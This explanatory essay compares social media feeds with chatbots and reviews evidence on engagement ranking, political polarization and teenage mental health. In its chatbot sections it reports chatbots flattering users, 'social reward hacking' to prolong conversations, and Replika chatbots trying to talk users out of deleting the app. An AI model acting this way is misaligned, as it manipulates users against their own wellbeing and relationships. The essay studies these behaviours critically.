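Some people think social media feeds are a poor guide to chatbots because they expect chatbots to do more harm. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. It also talks with that user alone, sometimes for months, and can come to seem like a friend. People who hold this view mostly agree that companies chase engagement, but they think chasing it is more dangerous when the product can talk.

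### Choosing posts and writing replies

Ranking software may find a post that suits the user, but it can't change the post. For this reason, the MIT researchers Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, described TikTok and its rivals as "bottlenecked by human content". They argued that generative AI doesn't have this limit because it can keep producing material to suit each user.

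Social media platforms choose from existing posts. They have so many, including some terrible ones, that this mainly limits how closely a post can fit one person. Suppose a platform has a million posts about loneliness, and each further detail of a user's situation, such as a recent move or a quarrel with a sister, rules out half of those that remain. After 10 details, about 1,000 posts still fit, and after 20, about one does. (Real details don't divide posts so evenly, but the number still shrinks fast.) A chatbot can write a reply that takes all 20 into account.

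A chatbot can also respond to objections. Users who dislike a reply can say why, and the next reply can address their reason, whereas scrolling past a post or tapping "not interested" gives the software no explanation. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the computer scientists Li, Jiang and Liu compare the two systems. Both observe the user, infer something, adapt and observe again. But a feed works from clicks and viewing time, while a chatbot works from what people say they fear or want, and it can ask them for more. The researchers hypothesize that this creates a tighter feedback loop.

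In practice, social media feeds and chatbots overlap. The supply of posts slowly adapts to the ranking. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the Northwestern University researchers Brady and Finkel note that people whose outrage earns likes learn to post more of it. Feeds also carry AI-generated posts now, and a feed that made a new video for each viewer would no longer be limited to existing posts. Millions of people can also enjoy the same dog video, so content can hold attention without being closely tailored to each viewer.

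### A lonely user at midnight

In a hypothetical case, a man moved to a new city two months ago. A friend who was going to drive four hours to visit him this weekend has canceled, and he is lying awake at midnight with his phone.

If he opens a video feed, the software ranks clips by what he and similar users have watched. It may show him a comedian, then advice on making friends, then a stranger declaring that nobody cares about men like him. He swipes past the advice and watches the stranger to the end, so the next batch contains more clips like the stranger's. He may feel worse afterward, but none of the clips is about his friend, because the software has no information about the friend.

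A user whose friend has canceled a visit can describe this to a chatbot and ask whether the friend still likes him. Suppose the chatbot suggests that the friend may just be tired and that the user could call tomorrow, and he objects that he is always the one who calls. The chatbot could point out that the friend had planned to drive four hours to see him. Or it could agree that the friendship sounds one-sided and offer to keep him company instead, which may well please him more that night. If the chatbot has a memory, it may bring up the one-sided friendship again the next time he mentions his friend.

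Li and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be acceptable by itself, but together they make other explanations harder to consider. The researchers offer the case as an illustration and do not claim that chatbots usually behave this way. The midnight example also gives some reason for hope, because the feed could not have produced the sensible reply about the four-hour drive either.

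### Intimacy with no one else present

People confided in machines long before ChatGPT. In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary knew it was only a program, yet she soon asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum became a strong critic of AI (Figueroa-Torres, 2025, *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*). But ELIZA was a laboratory experiment, and no company was trying to keep its users talking.

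One attraction of confiding in a machine is that it won't gossip or disapprove. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions describe confiding without the usual social consequences, and one autistic participant felt safer telling AI things because people would judge the oversharing. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked through the death of a father with a chatbot that recalled their earlier conversations. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a three-week study in which people confided more deeply in a chatbot that shared invented personal details about itself.

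Memory seems to matter too, as users in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said they shared more over time because their AI companion remembered past conversations. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* predicted that people would treat an AI assistant as a friend and mistakenly trust it to be discreet.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, propose that a relationship with a chatbot can feel mutual because the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, refers to a shared past and has a recognizable personality. They analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief toward a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study doesn't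 show how common such feelings are.

Nobody else takes part in these conversations. If the man in the example had complained over dinner, someone at the table might have mentioned that his friend has a sick child. In *Echo Chambers of One*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, the MIT researcher Pattie Maes warns of "bubbles of one", in which a user and a flattering chatbot arrive at a view of the world that no one else shares.

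### Competition for attachment

The Center for Humane Technology is a US nonprofit known for its criticism of social media. Daniel Barcay, who hosts the episode, argues that social media companies raced for people's attention and that chatbot companies now seem to be racing for people's affection and intimacy. In this view, a chatbot competes with the user's friends as well as with other apps.

The researcher Zak Stein develops the idea in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*. He uses "attachment" to mean the system that bonds infants to their caregivers and later shapes people's identities and relationships. He expects the worst damage among people who come to prefer intimacy with machines but never become ill enough for a diagnosis. A companion that never tires of them or challenges them gives them no practice at relationships with people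 who do. Stein compares the capture of attention to substance abuse and the capture of attachment to a bad relationship, which a person has to grieve after leaving.

Stein rejects the comparison with teddy bears, which children have always loved, because a bear never tries to convince a child that it is real or adapts its personality to keep the child interested. He wants companies to make chatbots narrow and rather boring, and to leave praise to people. A math tutoring chatbot, for instance, would report to a parent or teacher that a child was doing well.

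Parts of Stein's case are speculative. He suggests that prolonged use of chatbots can bring on psychosis-like states by disrupting mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when people act and when they watch others act. Scientists still disagree about how much those cells contribute to empathy. Stein also relies on the claim that therapy and companionship are the top use of AI. Mahari and Pataranutaporn rank sexual role play second among uses of ChatGPT. OpenAI's message counts contradict both claims.

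Even the word "attachment" may overstate the bond between people and chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a bond counts as attachment in the strict sense only if a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws on them as a secure base for exploring the world and suffers when separated. A review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by the psychologist Onour Impram, found that the studies did not demonstrate attachment in this sense. The review was not exhaustive, and a bond that does not meet the definition could still crowd out a friendship.

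The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle calls social media the "gateway drug" to artificial intimacy because it taught people to turn to a screen when they felt sad or bored, in the interview *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026). If she is right, social media helped prepare people to confide in chatbots. Turkle objects most to chatbots calling themselves "I", since no one is there to care about the user. Companies could remove the pronoun, but users might still become attached, since the Reddit posts suggest that people can grieve for a chatbot while knowing that it is not a person.

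### Socioaffective alignment

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that people bond with chatbots because chatbots give social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and appear to be the source of a message instead of a channel for other people's. Few people feel close to a recommendation system, though it may know just as much about them. Heavy use alone doesn't explain the bond, since people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones without coming to see them as friends. Personalization could deepen the bond by making a particular chatbot seem irreplaceable.

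Long relationships with chatbots create a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers have usually assumed that a user's preferences are already formed and stay fixed, but these relationships can change them. Suppose a user would at first rate a suggestion to call a friend 7 out of 10 and an evening of flattering chat 6. After a month of such evenings, the ratings might be 4 and 9. A system that pursued high ratings would gain more by changing the user's preferences (a 9) than by satisfying the original ones (a 7).

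Kirk and colleagues call this kind of outcome "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system uses flattery or emotional appeals to get longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's well-being. Chatbots on the companion app Replika, for example, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. The researchers worry most about cases that nobody intends, because those are harder to notice.

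Under socioaffective alignment, a company would judge a chatbot by its effect on the user's psychology over time as well as by individual replies. The company would have to make hard decisions about when to comfort users and when to challenge them. If it overrules what users want now for the sake of their long-term interests, it could easily become paternalistic.

### One author is easier to correct

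Because a chatbot company's own models write every reply, it also has more direct control over what users read than social media platforms ever had. Facebook could delete a post or lower its rank, but its users kept writing new ones. A developer that wants its chatbot to stop begging people to stay can change the one model, or the handful of models, behind it for everyone at once. Mahari and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that AI systems adapt to new rules more easily than people do. They imagine a companion that could become more flirtatious at the user's request, but only while the user showed no signs of isolation or addiction.

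Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that such control can be direct. By changing a single number, they increased or decreased a language model's relationship-seeking behavior toward the user, with little loss of coherence. OpenAI made corrections of this general kind when it withdrew its sycophantic update within days and later reduced the teasers.

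The same reach lets a bad update spread quickly. Begging a user to stay is also easier to forbid than excessive agreement, because begging is fairly easy to recognize, while judging whether agreement is excessive depends on whether the user was right. A sudden correction can hurt people too. Users of AI companions reported heartbreak after a change in sexual content rules and grief when services closed. A developer also has no control over its rivals' chatbots, and Mahari and Pataranutaporn warn that strict rules may drive providers to countries with looser ones.

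### No crowd to provoke

A chatbot also lacks the audience that made social media so volatile. UnHerd describes how huge numbers of Twitter users branded Justine Sacco a racist over a remark while she was on a flight to Cape Town, and how she lost her job. If a user made the same remark to a chatbot, no crowd would see it. The writer Dan Williams goes further, arguing that social media moved influence away from experts and that language models move it back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

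Brady and Finkel reply that much of the encouraging evidence comes from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge people's views. A company seeking engagement would have little reason to build one. They call AI "a more potent version" of social media's problems, though they blame the advertising business more than the technology. Both sides could be partly right, because the lack of a crowd protects people like Sacco but also leaves the man at midnight with nobody to tell him he is being unfair to his friend.

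### Evidence that would support or weaken the view

The best test of whether generation matters would randomly assign people to a chatbot that writes its own replies or to one that can only choose from replies written by people. If the first chatbot changed people's beliefs or habits more over several months, that would justify this view's emphasis on the difference between generating content and choosing it. To find out whether chatbots also pose a larger risk than social media, researchers would have to measure the same outcomes in people assigned to use a feed. The mapping by Li and colleagues is conceptual and does not compare the size of the harms.

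The evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who use AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive, but they may have been more trusting to begin with. In the four-week steering trial, Kirk and colleagues found that signs of attachment grew even as people's liking for the relationship-seeking models faded, which supports the view. But giving the model access to earlier conversations had mostly no effect, although participants noticed it, which counts against memory as a main cause, at least in conversations of five to ten minutes. The most relationship-seeking version also put people off, so a company can't keep deepening attachment by adding warmth, though it could still aim for the level that works best.

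The argument about correction can also be tested. After a company announces that it has removed a behavior, outside researchers could check whether the behavior returns in long conversations or later models, and whether users who miss it move to an app that still offers it.

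## What engagement ranking did to political content and attitudes

Critics of social media feeds tend to claim both that engagement ranking shows people more hostile political content than they would otherwise see and that this content changes what people think. Above all, they say, it makes people dislike supporters of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarization. The first claim could be true without the second, and the evidence for it is much better.

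Most of the studies report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much something varies between people or posts. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### What the ranking shows people

People may see angry tweets simply because they follow people who post them. To isolate the effect of the ranking, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in mixed order.

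The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24 SD) than the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD). They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but rated the political ones lower than those in the chronological set (by 0.18 SD). Re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted to see reduced both anger and hostility.

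The audit covered Twitter during a single period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But later work with other samples suggests a similar pattern. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred X users would see in the chronological and ranked feeds in the summer of 2023. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more from the ranking than liberal ones.

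Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. Researchers led by William Brady built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement had roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The researchers designed this ranking to resemble those of X and Meta but could not copy either exactly.

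Facebook fits the pattern less well. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content, as critics of ranking would expect. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the companies' ranking must have been reducing both.

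### Why hostile posts do well

A system that ranks posts by engagement promotes angry posts if people respond to them, and one experiment shows that they do. In the summer of 2022, researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube and gave them a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments from some of them for six weeks. It hid anything that, according to a classifier's estimate, at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers reports in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that people who saw less toxicity spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and saw and clicked fewer ads. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell very slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Users spent some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit.

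The same team then showed posts to 4,120 people in a survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want to read similar posts again, and they wanted more for some toxic posts. People can evidently be curious about a fight and still dislike watching it.

Low-quality news has a similar advantage. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analyzed every post on seven platforms in January 2024 that linked to a news site, more than 10 million in all. It compared each user's posts with one another, so a few popular accounts could not produce the result. On average, a user's links to the lowest-quality sites, such as Infowars, drew about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites, such as Reuters.

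The pattern also appeared on Mastodon, which does not rank posts by engagement, so users probably account for much of it. On X, the only platform with data on views, low-quality links also got more views, but that relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one with likes and reshares. High-quality news sources still received far more engagement in total, because people post many more links to them. The study supports a modest version of the complaint, that ranking by engagement reflects a preference people already have.

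### Facebook's own findings on its 2018 change

The 2018 change favored comments and reshares over likes. In the internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed for The Wall Street Journal, company researchers later wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage because it now spread further. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and it blamed the new ranking.

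Facebook's data scientists proposed several remedies. The company stopped using predictions of how far posts would be reshared to boost civic and health content. According to the memos, Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing long before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at the company, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that a team at Facebook worked to limit the damage.

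The company is right that polarization was growing before Facebook existed. Pollsters measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel toward each party from 0 to 100 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. Facebook opened in 2004, about halfway through that period.

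But the reply addresses a broader accusation than the one in the memos, which were mainly about what parties and publishers had started to post. On that narrower point the memos are useful evidence, because the employees who wrote them could see data that outsiders could not and had no obvious reason to make the company look bad. The Polish figure is weaker evidence because it is one party's estimate of its own behavior, and a party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame Facebook.

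### The 2020 election experiments

The largest tests of the second claim, that feeds change attitudes, came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 election. Each experiment changed one thing in the feeds of people who had agreed to take part:

- Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. Participants spent about half as much time on the platforms as the comparison group, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*.
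- Two more experiments, which Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) describes, tested the effect of reshared posts and cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third.
- For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), researchers drew on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed political ads from some of their feeds for six weeks.
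- Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed posts from pages, groups and accounts that had repeatedly published falsehoods. This cut exposure to such sources by about 70%.

None of these changes detectably affected polarization or the other political attitudes the researchers measured. This seriously weakens the case that a few months of a different feed would calm people down.

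Some of the changes were small, however. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, calculates in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the last experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw to begin with. Among the most exposed 2.5% of users, though, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups. The experiment found no effect on heavy consumers either, but that estimate is less precise because there were fewer of them. Rizoiu also notes that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so the study did not cover the ones they missed.

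A sharper dispute concerns the changes Meta made to its standard feed during the chronological-feed experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23. Around the November election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures, some designed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out this overlap in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). For part of the experiment, the comparison group was therefore using a version of Facebook with less misinformation than usual.

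Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during the emergency period. If the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed would have 59. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed would have about 78, or 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer. This calculation is rough because the emergency measures covered only about the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. On the other hand, a surge of election rumors may have hidden part of the drop.

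*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which responds to two of the project's researchers, adds that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The academics who led the project took no money from Meta and had the final say over what they published. But the project's independent evaluator described the arrangement as "independence by permission", because only Meta could run the experiments and it controlled the measuring tools.

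The dispute most weakens the idea that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It affects the finding on attitudes less, but does narrow it. In the weeks after the election, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Meta had temporarily restrained, so it can't show what effect the usual ranking would have had.

### Experiments that did find effects

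Researchers working without the companies' help have found some effects on attitudes, nearly all small. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to change X users' feeds in the summer of 2024. The study appeared in *Science* the following year. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

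The experiment lasted ten days, with a changed feed for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. For some participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and for others it added more. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers could no longer detect this in the survey afterward.

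Two degrees is a small change, though the researchers equate it with about three years of the national trend. The estimate for those who saw fewer hostile posts is also imprecise, ranging from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The participants were all partisans who used X on a computer and had a fair amount of politics in their feeds. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted.

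Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025, comparing five alternative rankings with the usual ones on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people. One of the five promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own party.

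The researchers found no effect on empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news or well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mostly in the two groups that saw added news or posts that defied political stereotypes. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day, and time on X rose by about 19 seconds. So a platform can make its feed calmer without losing much engagement, but its users may not appreciate the change. The effects were probably smaller because the experiment covered only computers, while most people scroll on their phones.

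Both studies tested rankings that researchers had designed. To test X's own ranking, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Neither feed changed how people felt about the two parties. But among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

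Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no effect on opinions. The researchers think this is because people kept following conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed, so those accounts still appeared in their chronological feed. This could also explain why the chronological feed made no difference on Facebook in 2020, since its users had already spent years with ranked feeds.

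The asymmetry might also arise because the users who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, only about a quarter of the total, differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. The shift also seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. The study covered one platform whose ranking favored conservative posts at the time, so it is weak evidence about other feeds. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects count as small, but that people have used ranked feeds for years, not just seven weeks.

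In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. In four earlier studies with simulated feeds and 7,295 participants, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal moral and emotional political posts were, and that this was linked to a greater intention to write such posts. People's intentions may be easier to change than their posting habits. The Bluesky result may also reflect the platform's left-leaning users or the experiment's short length of two months.

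These results conflict less than they appear to. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen, whereas switching between X's two feeds changes the mix of posts much less. If removing that many posts shifts feeling-thermometer ratings by only two degrees, switching feeds might well not shift them at all.

### Why experiments on individuals may miss effects on a society

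All of these experiments compare people with different feeds in the same country at the same time, so they can miss anything that reaches everybody. Suppose engagement ranking leads politicians to become more aggressive, and that this cools the average voter's feelings toward the other party by 5 degrees. The politicians are also on television, so it happens whichever feed the voter uses. Hostile posts in the voter's own feed cool those feelings by another 2 degrees. An experiment that cleaned up one person's feed would find the 2 degrees and miss the 5, because the comparison group would have been through the same 5. (The figures are invented.)

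The Polish party's account describes this sort of effect. The toxic-post experiment also gives some support, because people who saw less toxicity wrote less toxic posts themselves, which their friends would then have read. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would make a political debate as a whole consistently less segregated, even though experiments on individuals show no such change in polarization. Nobody has been able to check this estimate by changing the ranking for one whole country and leaving it alone in a similar one.

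Surveys may also measure the wrong things. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* cites an internal Facebook study in which large ranking changes had no effect on general measures such as well-being. The company's researchers concluded that they should ask people about specific experiences with content instead. General attitudes formed over decades are unlikely to change much in three months, whatever happens to the feed.

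These are good reasons not to treat the null results as proof that feeds are harmless, but they are not evidence of a large hidden effect. There is strong evidence that engagement ranking on Twitter showed people angrier and more partisan posts than a chronological feed did, and reasonably good evidence that large changes in how much hostile content people see can shift their feelings toward the other party by a degree or two. Nobody has shown that ranking caused the long rise in American polarization, and the experiments give little reason to think that a chronological feed would reverse it.

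### Confirmation instead of outrage

Outrage draws engagement in a feed partly because many people can respond to it, but a chatbot has no such audience. If users' approval shapes a chatbot's training, it is more likely to learn to agree with people than to provoke them.

The Twitter audit contains a hint of this. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the result was calmer and less partisan, but almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other side and less criticism of the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about as common. Users therefore saw more agreement with their own side. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer resembles that kind of stated preference more than a furious reply to a tweet does.

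The evidence that ranking by users' stated preferences shows them more from their own political side is only tentative, because the researchers had about twenty tweets per person to sort and half of those came from the engagement ranking. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the ranking showed less hostility toward political opponents without showing people more from their own side. A system can therefore follow users' stated preferences without flattering their politics, as long as it also rewards something else.

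A chatbot that agrees with its users can still foster hostility toward other people. A man who asks whether the other party's voters are stupid, and is told he has a point, may come away with the same contempt he would have learned from a feed of angry posts. If X's users are any guide, making the chatbot less agreeable later might not change his opinion of those voters.

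## What is known about feeds and teenage mental health

Young Americans' mental health worsened as social media spread. The number of 18- to 23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Researchers disagree sharply about how much of this decline social media caused. The largest experiment found that people felt slightly better after giving up Facebook or Instagram for several weeks, but it included nobody under 18.

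Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and author of *The Anxious Generation*, is the best-known critic of social media's effect on teenagers. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate two questions: whether ordinary use is safe for a teenager today, and whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety that followed. The second is harder to answer, because a product can harm many people without explaining a national trend.

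### The case for substantial harm

The average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media, including YouTube. Some of the harms that Haidt and Rausch list are direct, such as bullying, sexual blackmail and contact with predators. They know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience these harms every year. Researchers disagree mostly about whether heavy use also makes teenagers depressed or anxious.

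Haidt and Rausch argue that social media harms teenagers' mental health, citing several kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. Heavy users are more depressed than light users, heavy use often comes before the symptoms, and people who cut back tend to improve. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, researchers found that mental health worsened where high-speed internet arrived, most of all among young people. One American study found the reverse, which its authors attributed mainly to a stronger local economy. As with polarization, experiments on individuals may miss part of the effect, because when a whole school moves its social life online, even a girl without an account has fewer friends to meet in person.

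They ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, as a civil jury would. If social media is safe, children lose fairly little by being kept off it until 16, whereas wrongly declaring it safe could leave millions ill.

### The case that the evidence is weak or mixed

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring, unplugged* (2024). She objects that many of the book's graphs show only that two things rose together. She writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found a mix of null, small and inconsistent ones. Where social media use and depression are linked over time, she thinks it more likely that already troubled teenagers use the platforms more, or differently.

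Odgers cites a review by Amy Orben and an analysis of 72 countries by Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski. The analysis found no consistent link between well-being and the arrival of social media. She also points to other possible causes of distress in the United States, including poverty, opioids and school shootings. She supports considerable reform of the platforms, but argues that wrongly blaming social media could do harm by drawing attention away from those causes and from the shortage of help. American schools have one psychologist for every 1,119 students.

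International comparisons also support the skeptics. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *Executive summary*, report that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago. In the rest of the world, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', though social media is just as common. Haidt and Rausch cite a different comparison, in which 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories. Both findings can be true, because the first compares young people with adults and the second compares 15-year-olds with earlier 15-year-olds. Still, social media alone does not easily explain why young people's happiness has fallen relative to adults' in only some of the places that use it.

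People disagree partly because they read different sources. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) examined three prominent reports on the subject by scientific organizations. The reports reached different conclusions, and fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### What surveys can show

In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, cited by Haidt and Rausch, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Yet a 2022 review of 226 studies, led by Jeff Hancock, found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Haidt and Rausch object that this average combines depression with other measures, such as social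 well-being. The review's correlations for depression and anxiety were higher, at 0.13 and 0.18.

A correlation of 0.13 can describe the same data as a doubled risk, even though it sounds trivial because it means that social media use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. Suppose 250 of 1,000 girls are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the other 750. The correlation in this invented group is 0.13. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 25 of the 125 cases of depression. Some of the disagreement over whether the link is "small" is therefore about how to describe it.

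The survey can't show that heavy use caused the difference. A depressed girl may scroll at night because she can't sleep, or her parents' divorce may have led to both. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, says that time on social media predicts "basically zero" once researchers account for neuroticism, family and school. That test could be too strict. If classmates bully a girl online and she comes to hate school, adjusting for her feelings about school would hide some of the harm.

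Following the same teenagers for years helps show whether heavy social media use or symptoms came first. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. They say the studies Odgers relies on do not support her view that symptoms lead to heavy use and not the reverse. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a newer study with five years of data on more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but anxiety showed no such cycle. These findings concern compulsive use, so they apply less to teenagers who spend hours on social media but can easily stop.

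### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. Braghieri and colleagues combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges that had not.

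Suppose depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook and from 25% to 26% at one still waiting for it. The one-point rise at the second college is presumably due to something that affected students everywhere, such as a weak job market. The other two points of the rise at the first college are the estimated effect of Facebook. The method requires that the two colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, though the researchers obtained similar results with several other methods.

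Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers equate with an increase from 25 to 27 depressed students in every hundred. They think the main cause was students comparing themselves unfavorably with other students. The effect was larger for those living off campus, who may have been seeing parties they had missed.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, dismisses much of the survey evidence as hopelessly confounded but counts this study among the few whose design might reveal causes. The study also captures effects on a whole community, which experiments on individuals miss. But the Facebook it examined had no news feed, so if the site made students unhappy by showing them other people's lives, it did so without ranking anything for engagement. The study is therefore better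 evidence that social media can harm mental health than that optimizing for engagement does.

### What happens when people stop

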